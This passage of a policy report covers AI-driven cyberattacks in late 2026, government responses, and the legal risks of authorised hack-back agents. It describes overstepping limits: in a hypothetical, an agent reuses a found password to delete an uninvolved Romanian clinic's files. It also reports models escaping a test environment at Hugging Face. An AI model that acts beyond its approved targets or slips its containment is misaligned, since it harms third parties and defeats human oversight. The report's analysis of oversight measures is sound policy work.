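Most of the attempts in the last two cases apparently failed, though some break-ins may not be publicly known. A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes so little effort.

Britain's NCSC reported on 24 November that AI-driven attacks had risen noticeably since September, breaching some organizations and disrupting others. Weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. On 30 November CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. It did not give a number or name the agencies.

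The FBI launched a 90-day campaign called Countershift the same day. It runs until early March 2027, involves all 55 FBI field offices, and is open to everyone from the largest companies to county governments, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The FBI's advice covers six changes that defenders face. MeriTalk reports that the advice includes deciding in advance who may act in an emergency, knowing what the passwords used by software give access to, requiring human approval for important AI decisions, and planning to keep essential services running during an attack.

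The campaign offers practical help but no money to replace old equipment, though a small utility may need the money more. Britain has announced £60 million for the first phase of a national Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for defense, and £70 million for a center that looks for weaknesses in infrastructure, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Although the strategy emphasizes offense, American agencies announced only defensive responses to these attacks in November.

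### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

In spring 2026 Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security company Mandiant, predicted a "near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged", according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The autumn attacks support his prediction. An attacker loses nothing if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a defender's agent that makes the same mistake may shut down a hospital's records. Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He thinks defenders should first automate the lowest-risk actions, many of which involve advising a person without touching a system.

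Defenders also have advantages. They know their systems, can test them before an attacker does, and sometimes have access to better models. One fix to a common program can protect everyone who installs it. Ferren therefore wants as many defenders as possible to have advanced models, even if some attackers get them too. In June, he cited estimates that China's leading models were three to eight months behind the best American ones. If those estimates are right, the window that opened with Mythos in April would close between July and December 2026.

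After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a fix that does not break anything else, and release it. Every user must then install the fix. AI has so far sped up finding flaws far more than installing fixes. Suppose a model reports 1,000 possible flaws in a free program that thousands of companies use, and its volunteer developers can deal with 50 a week. They would need twenty weeks, even if no more reports arrived. If another model can find the same flaws, attackers could use them during that time. Each released fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone slow to install it. A water plant may be among the slowest, because it cannot easily stop its pumps for an update.

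CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommended in July that government and industry first fix the flaws the new models revealed and then deploy AI-enabled defenses, ideally within months. Gold Eagle could help fix those flaws, but it would have done little about most of the attacks the NCSC described. Those attackers mainly exploited default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak connections between programs, all of which any organization can correct without a frontier model.

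Cairncross made a similar point in September, saying that AI had exposed old problems and blaming the neglect of "basic cyber hygiene". General Timothy Haugh, the former head of Cyber Command, expected AI to do the most harm to under-resourced sectors and thought they would need federal help.

For now, AI seems to help attackers more than defenders when an organization's basic defenses are weak. It is much less clear whether this is also true for well-defended organizations. Agencies mostly describe the attacks they see, not the ones that AI tools stopped, and neither CISA nor the NCSC has published a count of attacks for the autumn. The NCSC's annual figures, reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, include 80 nationally significant attacks but end in August, just before the rise began.

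### When an agent exceeds its orders

Unlike attackers, American companies in the August 2026 program need permission for what their agents do, and the law makes an agent's mistakes more serious for them.

The case for exempting these companies from the anti-hacking law depends on the federal government supervising them. Cooper and Chertoff reason that an agent that gets around its operating limits or human oversight is, by definition, acting outside that supervision. The exemption may then no longer cover what the agent does.

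In the example of the gang that attacked the Ohio hospital, officials have approved entry to a server in Moldova to delete the stolen records, and the company gives the job to an agent. The agent finds a password there for another machine that holds a second copy of the records. It logs in and deletes that copy, along with other files. The machine belongs to a Romanian clinic that the gang had also hacked. The agent has pursued the goal it was given, but nobody approved the clinic as a target.

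The company might avoid a criminal conviction, because American prosecutors would generally have to prove that it meant to enter a computer without permission. Its position would be worse if it had known the agent tended to enter computers it wasn't meant to. The clinic could still sue for negligence, which does not require proof of intent.

A careless human operator could make the same mistake, but probably on one machine at a time, whereas an agent could repeat it on dozens before anyone read the first log. Crowell & Moring warn that companies could forfeit their bonds or face civil claims "at machine speed". The program's duty to stop and report an overreach also works only if somebody notices it. The Hugging Face incident shows that the risk is practical, since even a company that builds leading models failed to keep its own models inside a test environment.

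The company could fix part of this by requiring its agent to get an official's approval before entering any machine that is not on the approved list. It could enforce the rule by blocking the agent's connections to unapproved addresses. These measures would have protected the clinic, and they would leave a record of who decided what.

They would not solve the problem of identifying the right computer. In the earlier example, the gang's Malaysian address passed traffic to a server in Virginia, so an agent could stay within its list of addresses and still reach the wrong computer. An official who approves a target also relies largely on what the company and its agent report. If the agent mistakes the clinic's machine for the gang's and the official agrees, the clinic still loses its files, although the company has a better legal defense.

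Approval also takes time. The United States, Britain and three allies warn in guidance that agents can act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. An official who receives a hundred requests an hour will either slow the operation to human speed, which removes much of the reason for using an agent, or start approving requests without reading them. The NCSC also recommends an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, which can prevent further deletions but cannot reverse those already made.

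The program's directors could reduce these risks by giving agents less autonomy at riskier steps. An agent could analyze malware and draft proposals freely, since neither involves entering anyone's system. It would need an official's approval to enter a new machine, and a person at the company would have to carry out anything destructive. These limits would slow operations somewhat at the steps where a mistake does the most harm.

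Cyber Command does not depend on the contractors' legal argument, but its agents could also stray and damage a system belonging to a nuclear-armed state. OpenAI's models were inside Hugging Face's systems a month after Trump's 5 June memorandum required AI systems for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".
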